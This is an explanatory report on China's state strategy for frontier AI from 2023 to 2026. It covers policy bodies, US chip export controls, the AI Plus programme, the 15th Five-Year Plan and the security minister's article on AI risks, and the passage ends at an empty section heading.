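# China's government strategy toward frontier AI and its mobilisation of compute and talent since 2023

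## How China makes technology policy, and what frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The United States and China lead the field. In China, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build the best-known models, while the state sets goals, pays for research, plans data centres and decides which foreign hardware Chinese companies may use. The state has had a national plan for AI since 2017. Since 2023 it has concentrated on skilled people and compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Over the same period the US government has tried to stop China from getting the best AI chips. Some analysts think Beijing's ultimate goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Others think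 it mainly wants to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices.

### From the Politburo to the provinces

The Chinese Communist Party directs the Chinese state, so a technology priority usually starts with the Party's leaders. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, heads the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials. The Politburo regularly holds a "collective study session", at which an expert lectures on one subject and Xi gives a speech. State media then publish a summary, which officials at every level read to learn what their superiors now care about, even though no laws are passed or money allocated at the session.

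Over the past decade, Xi has used Party commissions to put a layer of Party management on top of the government. In March 2023, the Party created one for science, the Central Science and Technology Commission. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, write that it absorbed three older "leading small groups" under the State Council, China's cabinet. Those groups mostly coordinated between ministries, while the commission makes policy and can issue documents in its own name. Naughton and colleagues conclude that the Party has taken the top-level design of science policy away from the State Council.

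Chinese leaders set up similar bodies after the split with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, after Western sanctions in 1989, and after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The first coordinated 26 ministries and 900 other entities in the drive for nuclear weapons and missiles. The Party's current version of this approach, which it calls the new nationwide system, concentrates state, company and university resources on a chosen technology. As Naughton and colleagues point out, the old method suited a handful of military projects and relied heavily on copying foreign technology. The new one has to cover whole industries and produce original work in a market economy.

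It is unclear how much the commission does about AI. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) pieced together its activities from state media and scattered disclosures by ministries and local governments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, an engineer by training, chairs the commission. Its office sits inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, it seems to meet about four times a year, and it approves laboratories, large research projects and some spending rules. Provinces have set up matching commissions. Goodrich found almost no public references linking the commission to semiconductors or AI, and inferred that it works on both out of public view, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

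The State Council and its ministries turn priorities into programmes. The two most important bodies for AI are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which runs economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees chips, telecoms and industry. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* ranks the NDRC as arguably the most powerful department at ministry level. Five-year plans, of which the fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030, give all these bodies common goals. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that such plans shape public investment and what local governments do.

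*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces this chain through three events in 2025. In April, the Politburo held a study session on AI. At a meeting in June, MIIT studied Xi's instructions and told its subordinate units to plan for large models in manufacturing. In August, the State Council issued a document, known as AI Plus, on spreading AI through the economy. Johnson's larger thesis about AGI is contested, but the meetings and documents are on the public record.

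Provinces and cities also act on their own initiative. Beijing's city government issued measures in May 2023 to pool compute and pay for research on large models, more than two years before the State Council's document. Anhui, an inland province, had its own AI plan for 2023 to 2025. It co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 project teams, and some winners could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. Johnson describes local governments as testbeds for the central government. They are also rivals, and Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, count competition between regional clusters for talent and capital among the forces that have pushed Chinese AI forward.

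### How binding each document is

Chinese policy arrives in many kinds of document, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Document | Who issues it | What force it has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech or study session | Xi or the Politburo | No legal force, but it tells officials what to prioritise |
| Plan or outline | The Party's leadership, the State Council, a ministry or a province | Sets goals and assigns tasks to officials |
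| Opinion or notice | Usually the State Council, a ministry or a province | Instructs lower levels of government, which work out the details |
| Departmental or local rule | A ministry or a local government | Legally binding |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Legally binding, and outranks rules |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Outranks everything except the constitution |

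Signatures help to distinguish State Council regulations from ministry rules. A regulation needs an order signed by the Premier, while the head of a ministry signs its rules, according to the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014). Only laws, regulations and rules count as legislation. Most other documents are what Chinese officials call "red-headed" documents, after the letterhead. Horsley's *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* reports a conservative estimate that there are millions of them.

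These documents still bind people in practice, which is why the State Council tried to limit their use in 2018. Since then, an agency may not use one to create a new licence, penalty or extra obligation without a basis in law. A company that challenges an official decision in court can ask the judges to review the document behind it, although Horsley notes that courts cannot review such a document on its own. An opinion such as AI Plus therefore works mainly through officials, and can redirect budgets across the country without imposing a direct legal duty on any private company.

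Goodrich lists China's science and technology plan for 2021 to 2035 among the documents that the government has not published and probably never will.

### The starting point before 2023

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It aimed to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also listed research topics, one of which Johnson translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Johnson treats this as the origin of a Chinese AGI policy. But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and one item in a long research agenda is weak evidence of an AGI policy.

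In October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xi called the technology a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global scientific competition, and urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers". He also tied AI to industrial upgrading and productivity, and stressed Chinese control of key technologies. He did not use the term AGI, and the speech can be read as support for either a race to general intelligence or an industrial policy. The leadership had called AI a matter of national power four years before ChatGPT appeared and Washington restricted AI chip exports to China as a whole.

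### Chips, electricity, data and researchers

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the text a little better. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to produce answers.

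Both consume compute, on different schedules. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running takes about two. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

- **Training:** 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 17 days.
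- **Running:** 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. After 30 trillion tokens the running has used as much compute as the training did. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day gets there in a month.

A country can therefore have enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve it to everyone who wants it. Training and running a model also overlap more than they used to, because developers now train models partly by running them repeatedly on problems and rewarding the successes.

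An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Training spreads a single job over thousands of chips, so the links between them must be fast as well as the chips themselves. Running a model often depends less on a chip's raw speed than on how quickly it can read from its memory, which is why AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. A chip can also do more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers. China reports its national compute in EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second), but a figure in this unit means little unless the precision is stated.

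The second input is electricity to run the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 10,000 in the example can draw 7 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and the largest sites hold many times that number of chips. The third input is data. The early stages of training use text, code and images in bulk, and the later stages use carefully chosen examples and problems.

Researchers determine how well a laboratory uses the other three, since a badly designed training run can waste weeks of compute and a better method can do the same work with fewer chips. Jin and colleagues cite a more than 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 in the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Better hardware explains some of that drop, and smaller and more efficient models explain much of the rest.

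### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

Of these inputs, chips are the one a foreign government can influence most. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American technology needs an export licence. It also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence for controlled goods. Before 2022, its measures against China mostly targeted individual companies, such as the telecoms and chip firm Huawei.

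In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on China as a whole, covering advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The official reason, given in the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is that the chips help China develop weapons and surveillance systems, in part through the AI models that developers train on them. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek trained models on the latter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the new versions differed in the speed of the links between chips, which fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

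In October 2023, the Bureau began basing its controls on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which meant the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. It also extended the controls to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less raw speed than the H100 but fast memory, making it a good substitute for running models but a poor one for training them.

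In December 2024, the Bureau restricted exports to all of China of high-bandwidth memory and of tools for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also extended its controls to more goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which brought South Korean firms operating in China under the rules.

In 2025 the United States tightened some export controls and loosened others. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to stop China from getting advanced chips through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had required a licence for the H20, but in August it approved H20 sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. In May it also began requiring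 licences for chip-design software, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In September the Bureau extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it later suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

**January 2026.** President Trump had announced in December that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then the Bureau had reviewed applications for such chips under a "presumption of denial".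 For the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance it now decides case by case, if the exporter can show that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers;
- shipments to China will not exceed half the volume that the exporter ships to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips;
- the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely.

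The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips and to sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. A licence also does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing has set its own limits on purchases of Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, a small cluster by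 frontier standards. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

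## How China's leaders came to treat AI as a strategic contest, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the United States placed its first AI chip controls on China as a whole. OpenAI did not offer it in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build their own versions. The search company Baidu launched one, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and the Politburo responded in April. Over the next three and a half years, Chinese leaders spoke about AI at greater length and tied it more closely to rivalry with other countries, but most of the tasks they gave officials involved putting AI to use.

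### ChatGPT and the first responses

On 28 April 2023, the Politburo held its regular spring meeting on the economy. The official summary had one sentence on AI, in which the leaders told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, create good conditions for innovation, and guard against risks. The term, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, was new in a Politburo summary, and the timing suggests that ChatGPT prompted it. At their next economic meeting, in July, the leaders dropped *tongyong* ("general") and called only for AI to develop safely, so the April wording did not yet amount to a strategy.

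On 18 October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's overseas infrastructure scheme. The initiative opposed exclusive blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development. The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip export controls the day before. The forum was long planned, so the timing was probably a coincidence, but Xi obviously had the United States in mind.

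Premier Li Qiang introduced the phrase "AI Plus" into national policy on 5 March 2024 in his government work report, the annual statement of the cabinet's plans. The phrase echoed "Internet Plus", a slogan from the 2015 report, and had no targets or budget attached. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, connect it to "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from technology instead of from more labour and construction. The economy was weak, and the government wanted a new source of growth to replace property. In July 2024, the Central Committee, the Party body of several hundred officials that formally elects the Politburo, also called for a system to supervise AI safety.

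By the end of 2024, the leadership had adopted a slogan for spreading AI, taken a diplomatic position against American restrictions and promised safety rules, but it had not yet told the country to mobilise around AI.

### DeepSeek and the private entrepreneurs

On 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. It was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run its trained parameters. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion.

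R1 had political appeal in Beijing. DeepSeek had built its models with Nvidia chips weakened to comply with US export controls, so its success looked like evidence that the controls were failing. That evidence was weaker than it looked, because the chips were still American and still powerful. On the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Li Qiang collected comments on the coming year's work report. Within weeks, local governments were installing R1 in their offices.

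But the state had not planned this success. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the Party had spent several years disciplining private technology companies, starting with its suspension of Ant Group's share offering in November 2020. On 17 February 2025, Xi held a symposium with private entrepreneurs, his first since 2018. The guests included Liang, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, who had largely disappeared from public life after the suspension. Xi told them it was time for private companies to show what they could do.

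Xi's message at the event was about the private economy in general, not AI in particular, and one of the six entrepreneurs who spoke runs an animal feed company. Still, the guest list showed which private companies the Party now wanted to be seen with. The change in attitude also lasted. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, notes that the 2021 plan had a single call to strengthen companies' role in innovation, while the 2026 plan gives the subject a chapter. The new plan also promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners when they work on state-funded projects. Murphy's explanation is that China has long done much of its best research in state universities and institutes, which are poor at turning it into products.

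### The April 2025 study session

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, six and a half years after the first. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The session took place ten days after Nvidia disclosed the new licence requirement for the H20, and at the height of a tariff war between China and the United States.

Xi said that China's overall strength in AI had leapt forward but that weaknesses remained in basic theory and key technologies. He told the Party to face the gap and redouble its efforts. In his 2018 speech he had called in general terms for Chinese control of key technologies. This time he named high-end chips and basic software, and said China should build a complete system of AI hardware and software under its own control. He also invoked the new nationwide system.

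This is the closest thing on the public record to an order to mobilise. But in the same speech Xi also asked for a focus on applications, called AI a potential public good for the whole world, and warned of risks China had never faced before. He wanted systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

He also worried about waste, as provinces following the leadership's signals pursued the same industries. At a conference on cities in July 2025, he complained that new projects always seemed to involve AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province really had to develop them.

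### What the AI Plus opinions ask for

The State Council published its opinions on AI Plus on 26 August 2025, turning Li Qiang's slogan into a programme with six fields:

- **Science and technology:** using AI to speed up discovery and product development.
- **Industry:** factories, farms and services, as well as new companies built around AI from the start.
- **Consumption:** AI phones and computers, connected cars, home robots and new kinds of service.
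- **Wellbeing:** jobs, education, health and care for the elderly.
- **Government:** administration, public safety and environmental monitoring.
- **International cooperation:** sharing AI with other countries, and global rules with the United Nations at their centre.

A further part covers what all six depend on, including better models, data, computing power, open-source software, skilled people and security. The State Council set goals for three dates:

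| Date | Adoption target | Wider goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | Over 70% | Broad and deep use of AI in the six fields |
| 2030 | Over 90% | The "intelligent economy" becomes an important source of growth |
| 2035 | None | A new stage of the intelligent economy and society |

The percentages refer to the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications". Kong and Li describe the target in much the same way. A terminal is a device such as a phone, computer or car, and an agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps. The State Council did not say what the 90% is a share of. It could be people, households, companies or devices, and the difficulty of the target depends heavily on which. If a phone with a built-in AI assistant counts, ordinary phone replacement might take China most of the way to 90% by 2030.

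*Inside China's mind on AI*, a column for the news site Axios (VandeHei, 2026), gives the goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy by 2030", a much larger claim than the document supports. *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Zhao and Zhou, 2026), cites an MIIT figure from August 2026 that AI had reached over 30% of China's larger manufacturers. This figure counts companies that use AI at all, so it cannot measure progress towards the 90% target, but it suggests how far China is from having AI in 90% of its economy.

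In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati regards the numbers as aspirations. They show officials and companies where the central government wants them to put their effort, while sectoral and provincial plans contain more detailed instructions. The vague definition of the 90% target fits this reading, because the government would have to decide how to calculate the figure before it could punish officials for missing it.

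### The 15th Five-Year Plan as a political statement

The Central Committee approved recommendations for the new five-year plan in October 2025. The recommendations called for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the full plan in March 2026.

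Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in its 2021 predecessor. VandeHei also gives 52 but calls it "5x more" than five years earlier, which would mean that the 2021 plan had about nine or ten. Neither explains how he counted. The increase is steep on either figure, but a word count is a rough measure of attention, and each use of the slogan "AI Plus" raises the total.

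The plan's structure is a useful check on the count. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has 18 parts and 62 chapters, and no chapter title includes the words "artificial intelligence". The chapter that VandeHei describes as devoted to computing power also covers algorithms and data. It is in a part on "Digital China", and other parts cover farming, housing, pensions and the armed forces. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues in the DigiChina forum that AI has become the "organizing logic" for industrial change as a whole. This is a fair reading of the chapters on industry and technology, but the plan covers much more.

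The plan's tone is harsher than its chapter list. The opening chapter warns that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever". Sinocism's bilingual edition, *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, shows that the Chinese word for "rivalry" here is *boyi*, which is also the "game" in "game theory" and suggests players who respond to each other's moves. Triolo finds the plan more driven by security than the 2021 plan, which the government drafted before the main chip controls and before generative AI became a central field of competition.

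Chorzempa points to the plan's military metaphors, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and to its aim of winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". The quotations are accurate, but the words about competition come from a passage on China's development in general, where the planners promise to remove bottlenecks and strengthen weak links across the economy and do not mention AI. The military metaphors are also poor evidence of a new attitude, because the Party has long talked this way about domestic problems. In 2017, for example, it declared "tough battles" against poverty, pollution and financial risk.

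Chorzempa compares China's approach with that of the United States. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration sought "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is stronger language than anything he quotes from the Chinese plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open-source models. They differ mainly over the state's role. Washington wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing also organises computing networks, a national data market and the development of chips that do not depend on American suppliers.

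Half of the plan's opening diagnosis concerns the domestic economy rather than rivalry. It describes sluggish demand, an "acute" contradiction between strong supply and weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and new economic problems caused by demographic change.

### From the Shanghai speech to the October plenum

Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025, and Xi opened it himself on 17 July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for open source and shared standards, and asked countries to recognise the "important role" of the United Nations. He wanted AI to remain "always under human control" and repeated his 2025 language on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning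 system. By then, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, existed in Shanghai.

Xi did not describe AI as a contest between powers. He came closest by opposing "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese criticism of American controls, and saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

Chinese viewers had heard a different emphasis three days before the speech, when the state broadcaster CCTV opened *人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (2026) with Xi's line from the 2018 study session about AI as a strategic lever in global competition. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, contrasts the Shanghai speech with a Reuters report that regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models.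 Tan thinks Beijing wants the rest of the world to depend on Chinese technology while keeping control of the most valuable parts. The speech is therefore weak evidence of whether Xi sees a contest, since he was speaking to the countries whose support he would want in one.

On 30 July, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026) lists AI alongside infrastructure and basic research. The leaders wanted to implement AI Plus, encourage new forms of the "smart economy" and improve the governance of AI. Most of the rest of the summary is about demand, debt, housing and employment. AI had a small place at this economic meeting, as it did in April 2023, but the leaders could now refer to an existing programme.

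The CPC Central Committee held its annual plenum, or full meeting, from 26 to 29 October 2026. Its *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) gives the subject as "full and rigorous Party self-governance", which means discipline and the fight against corruption. The Chinese text, *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), does not mention AI. The plenum also passed a resolution, *中共中央关于持之以恒推进全面从严治党若干重大问题的决定* (2026). Near the beginning, it lists rapid digital and "intelligent" development among the changes that make Chinese society more varied and harder to govern.

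This silence does not mean that AI had lost importance, because the previous plenum had dealt with the five-year plan and this one prepared the Party for its next congress, in late 2027. The plenum did affect the technology bureaucracy by confirming the expulsion from the Party of Jin Zhuanglong, the MIIT minister until 2025.

Two weeks later, the NDRC explained how it would extend AI Plus. According to CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026), the commission will prioritise using AI for work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, complicated or difficult, such as mining, working at heights and disaster relief. It also plans national sites where companies in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine can test AI before using it widely.

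### Export controls, rival models or problems at home

American export controls are the most common explanation for the change. They explain one part of it well, the demand for Chinese chips and software. Xi named these technologies in April 2025, just after the United States restricted the H20. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the controls also pushed planners to get more out of the computing hardware China already has.

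But the controls cannot explain why the leadership began to care about AI, because the national AI plan of 2017 and the study session of 2018 both came before them. They also do not explain AI Plus very well. Putting AI into every factory and hospital takes more computing power, so it is an odd response to a shortage of chips. When Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Beijing did not ease its push for self-reliance. Arcesati notes that Xi did not seem especially pleased, and takes this as a sign that it remained the priority. Xi may also have expected the permission not to last. Either way, the policy no longer depends on how strict the controls are at any given time.

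The shock of new models explains the timing better. The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 came five months after ChatGPT, and nothing else plausibly explains the new term. DeepSeek's effect is harder to separate from that of other events in early 2025. Li Qiang had launched AI Plus ten months before R1, so DeepSeek did not inspire it, but the study session, the six fields and the adoption targets all followed within about seven months of R1. DeepSeek most likely made Chinese leaders more confident. ChatGPT had shown them that they were behind, and DeepSeek suggested that a Chinese company could catch up, even with restricted chips. It also gave the government a theme for its diplomacy. In the work report of March 2026, which Chorzempa quotes, the government boasted that Chinese models had "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem". This account is inferred from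 the order of events, since no published document records why Xi acted when he did.

Domestic needs explain most of the programme. Kong and Li link AI policy to the government's attempt to manage a structural slowdown by raising productivity. Arcesati describes a leadership that treats AI as a cure for nearly everything, including ageing, weak consumption and climate change. China has good reason to want robots in its factories and AI in its clinics, because its population has fallen for four years in a row and, as VandeHei points out, it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people.

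Automation might help with a shortage of workers in 2040, but in 2026 it could take jobs from young people and leave consumers with less to spend. VandeHei gives a youth unemployment rate of 19%, and the planners themselves complain of weak demand. VandeHei thinks Chinese leaders do not worry much about losing white-collar jobs, but Arcesati, writing some months earlier, found that unemployment caused by AI had slowly entered official debate. The NDRC's plans of November 2026 fit Arcesati's account better, because the commission promised to deal with AI's effects on society and chose to start with jobs that few people want. Domestic needs alone would probably have led to a more cautious programme than AI Plus, and competition with the United States is a plausible reason for the hurry.

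### A race or a development programme?

Whether China is in an AI race depends partly on what "race" means. In the American debate it usually means competing to build AGI first, and company leaders who predict AGI's arrival have framed that debate. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, argues that the Chinese government has steered discussion towards present-day AI through slogans such as AI Plus. The 2026 plan includes a call to "explore" the development of AGI, but the leadership's speeches and meeting summaries between 2023 and 2026 set no date for reaching it.

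The leaders describe a different kind of competition, in which they want China to lead in industrial uses of AI and to hold the "initiative", which in practice means that no foreign government can cut off its technology. A country can pursue both aims for decades without reaching a point at which anyone has won. Both also fit a development programme, because a factory that runs on Chinese AI raises productivity and reduces dependence on the United States. In the 2018 sentence that CCTV repeated in July 2026, AI is described as a means both of winning global competition and of upgrading Chinese industry.

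How much China's leaders emphasise competition depends on the audience and the occasion. It is prominent in study sessions and in the opening pages of plans, where they explain to officials why the work matters. Lists of tasks are mostly about adoption, and speeches to foreigners are about cooperation. Ministries follow the task lists in emphasising adoption. At a press conference in August 2026, MIIT's vice-minister Xin Guobin promised to let applications drive innovation, Zhao and Zhou report, and the NDRC used almost the same words in November. But MIIT also promised to support frontier development, including high-end training chips and "world models", AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

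The security services instead emphasised AI-driven "cognitive warfare against China", which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of publicly in September 2026, according to VandeHei.

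## What the security services and the armed forces want from AI

Chen's ministry, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. It also guards the Communist Party against political threats, which is why Chen worried about propaganda before stolen secrets or hacked power stations. That order of priorities comes from a doctrine Xi set out in 2014.

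### Party rule as the first security interest

In April 2014, Xi presented a "holistic" concept of national security at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission, which he chaired. He named eleven fields, including culture, the environment, and science and technology, and officials have since added others, such as data and AI. Political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power, is the foundation for the rest. The National Security Law of 2015 includes this ranking and requires the state to develop key technologies under Chinese control.

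AI was part of China's security doctrine before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021, the Politburo reviewed a National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025 and asked for better governance of AI security, according to *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a cybersecurity policy review published in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of China's internet regulator. The National Security Commission repeated the request in May 2023.

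The concept can justify both promoting AI and restricting it. It treats dependence on American chips as a security problem, which is a reason for the state to pay for Chinese ones, but it also covers chatbots that criticise the Party, which is a reason to restrict them. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who promises *anquan* in AI may mean preventing a model from escaping human control or preventing it from discussing politically sensitive subjects.

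### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September 2026, Chen published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*. Cowhig (2026) translated it into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. In the title, Chen calls for both a "security barrier" around AI and the technology's orderly development. Officials read such articles as statements of a ministry's priorities.

Chen began with competition, calling AI the "main battlefield" of global technological competition and a new *saidao* for strategic *boyi*, or rivalry, between major powers, according to the Chinese text quoted in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). Cowhig translates *saidao* as "arena". The word literally means "racetrack", but Chinese business people use it for any promising line of industry, so it does not show on its own that Chen sees a race with a finish line.

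He then set out eight principles drawn from Xi's statements. The first is to treat AI as a strategic industry. The second is to use the new nationwide system, rely on Chinese technology and put applications first, with innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". The head of the security service was endorsing mobilisation, but this is weak evidence of his own opinion. The wording closely follows Xi's speech of April 2025, as summarised in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), and a minister writing about AI could hardly have left out Xi's points.

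His six risks are more informative. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a reprint on the Chinese finance site JRJ, gives them in this order:

| Risk | What Chen describes |
| --- | --- |
| Political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" |
| Cyberattack and defence | Models that find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks on critical infrastructure |
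| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies collecting and profiling data with AI, and Chinese users putting sensitive material into foreign AI products |
| Unbalanced technological development | Foreign blacklists, technology controls, monopolies over standards and closed-source models |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible |
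| Military struggle | More precise sensing, judgement and strikes, with the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel as the example |

Chen introduced the political risk by writing that, by June 2026, China had more than 500 million users of AI products and its models processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user, far more than people use by chatting, so companies and automated software probably account for most of the tokens. The number of users matters more to his argument, because each user could read or write something the Party does not want online. He did not name a country, platform or campaign behind the "cognitive warfare".

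Chen was more specific about hacking. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade", in which AI finds vulnerabilities on an industrial scale and automated attackers face automated defenders. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Martin also notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, gave a similar warning in June. Reports of software vulnerabilities have since reached record levels, but cyberattacks have not risen in proportion.

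The fourth item is a complaint about American trade policy, which is unusual in a list of AI risks but fits the holistic concept, under which a foreign government's power to withhold technology is itself a threat. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, describes Chen as seeing AI's risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Leaders of American AI companies were calling for slower development at the time, but Chen did not mention them, and Bloomberg found no sign that he had timed his article to match their appeals.

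Most of his proposals would add to the state's work without slowing AI. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and faster progress on AI-specific laws. He also wanted more research on chips and basic software. The security agencies could run the reviews and the platform, but the chip research would fall mainly to the economic and science ministries.

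### What changed after 2023

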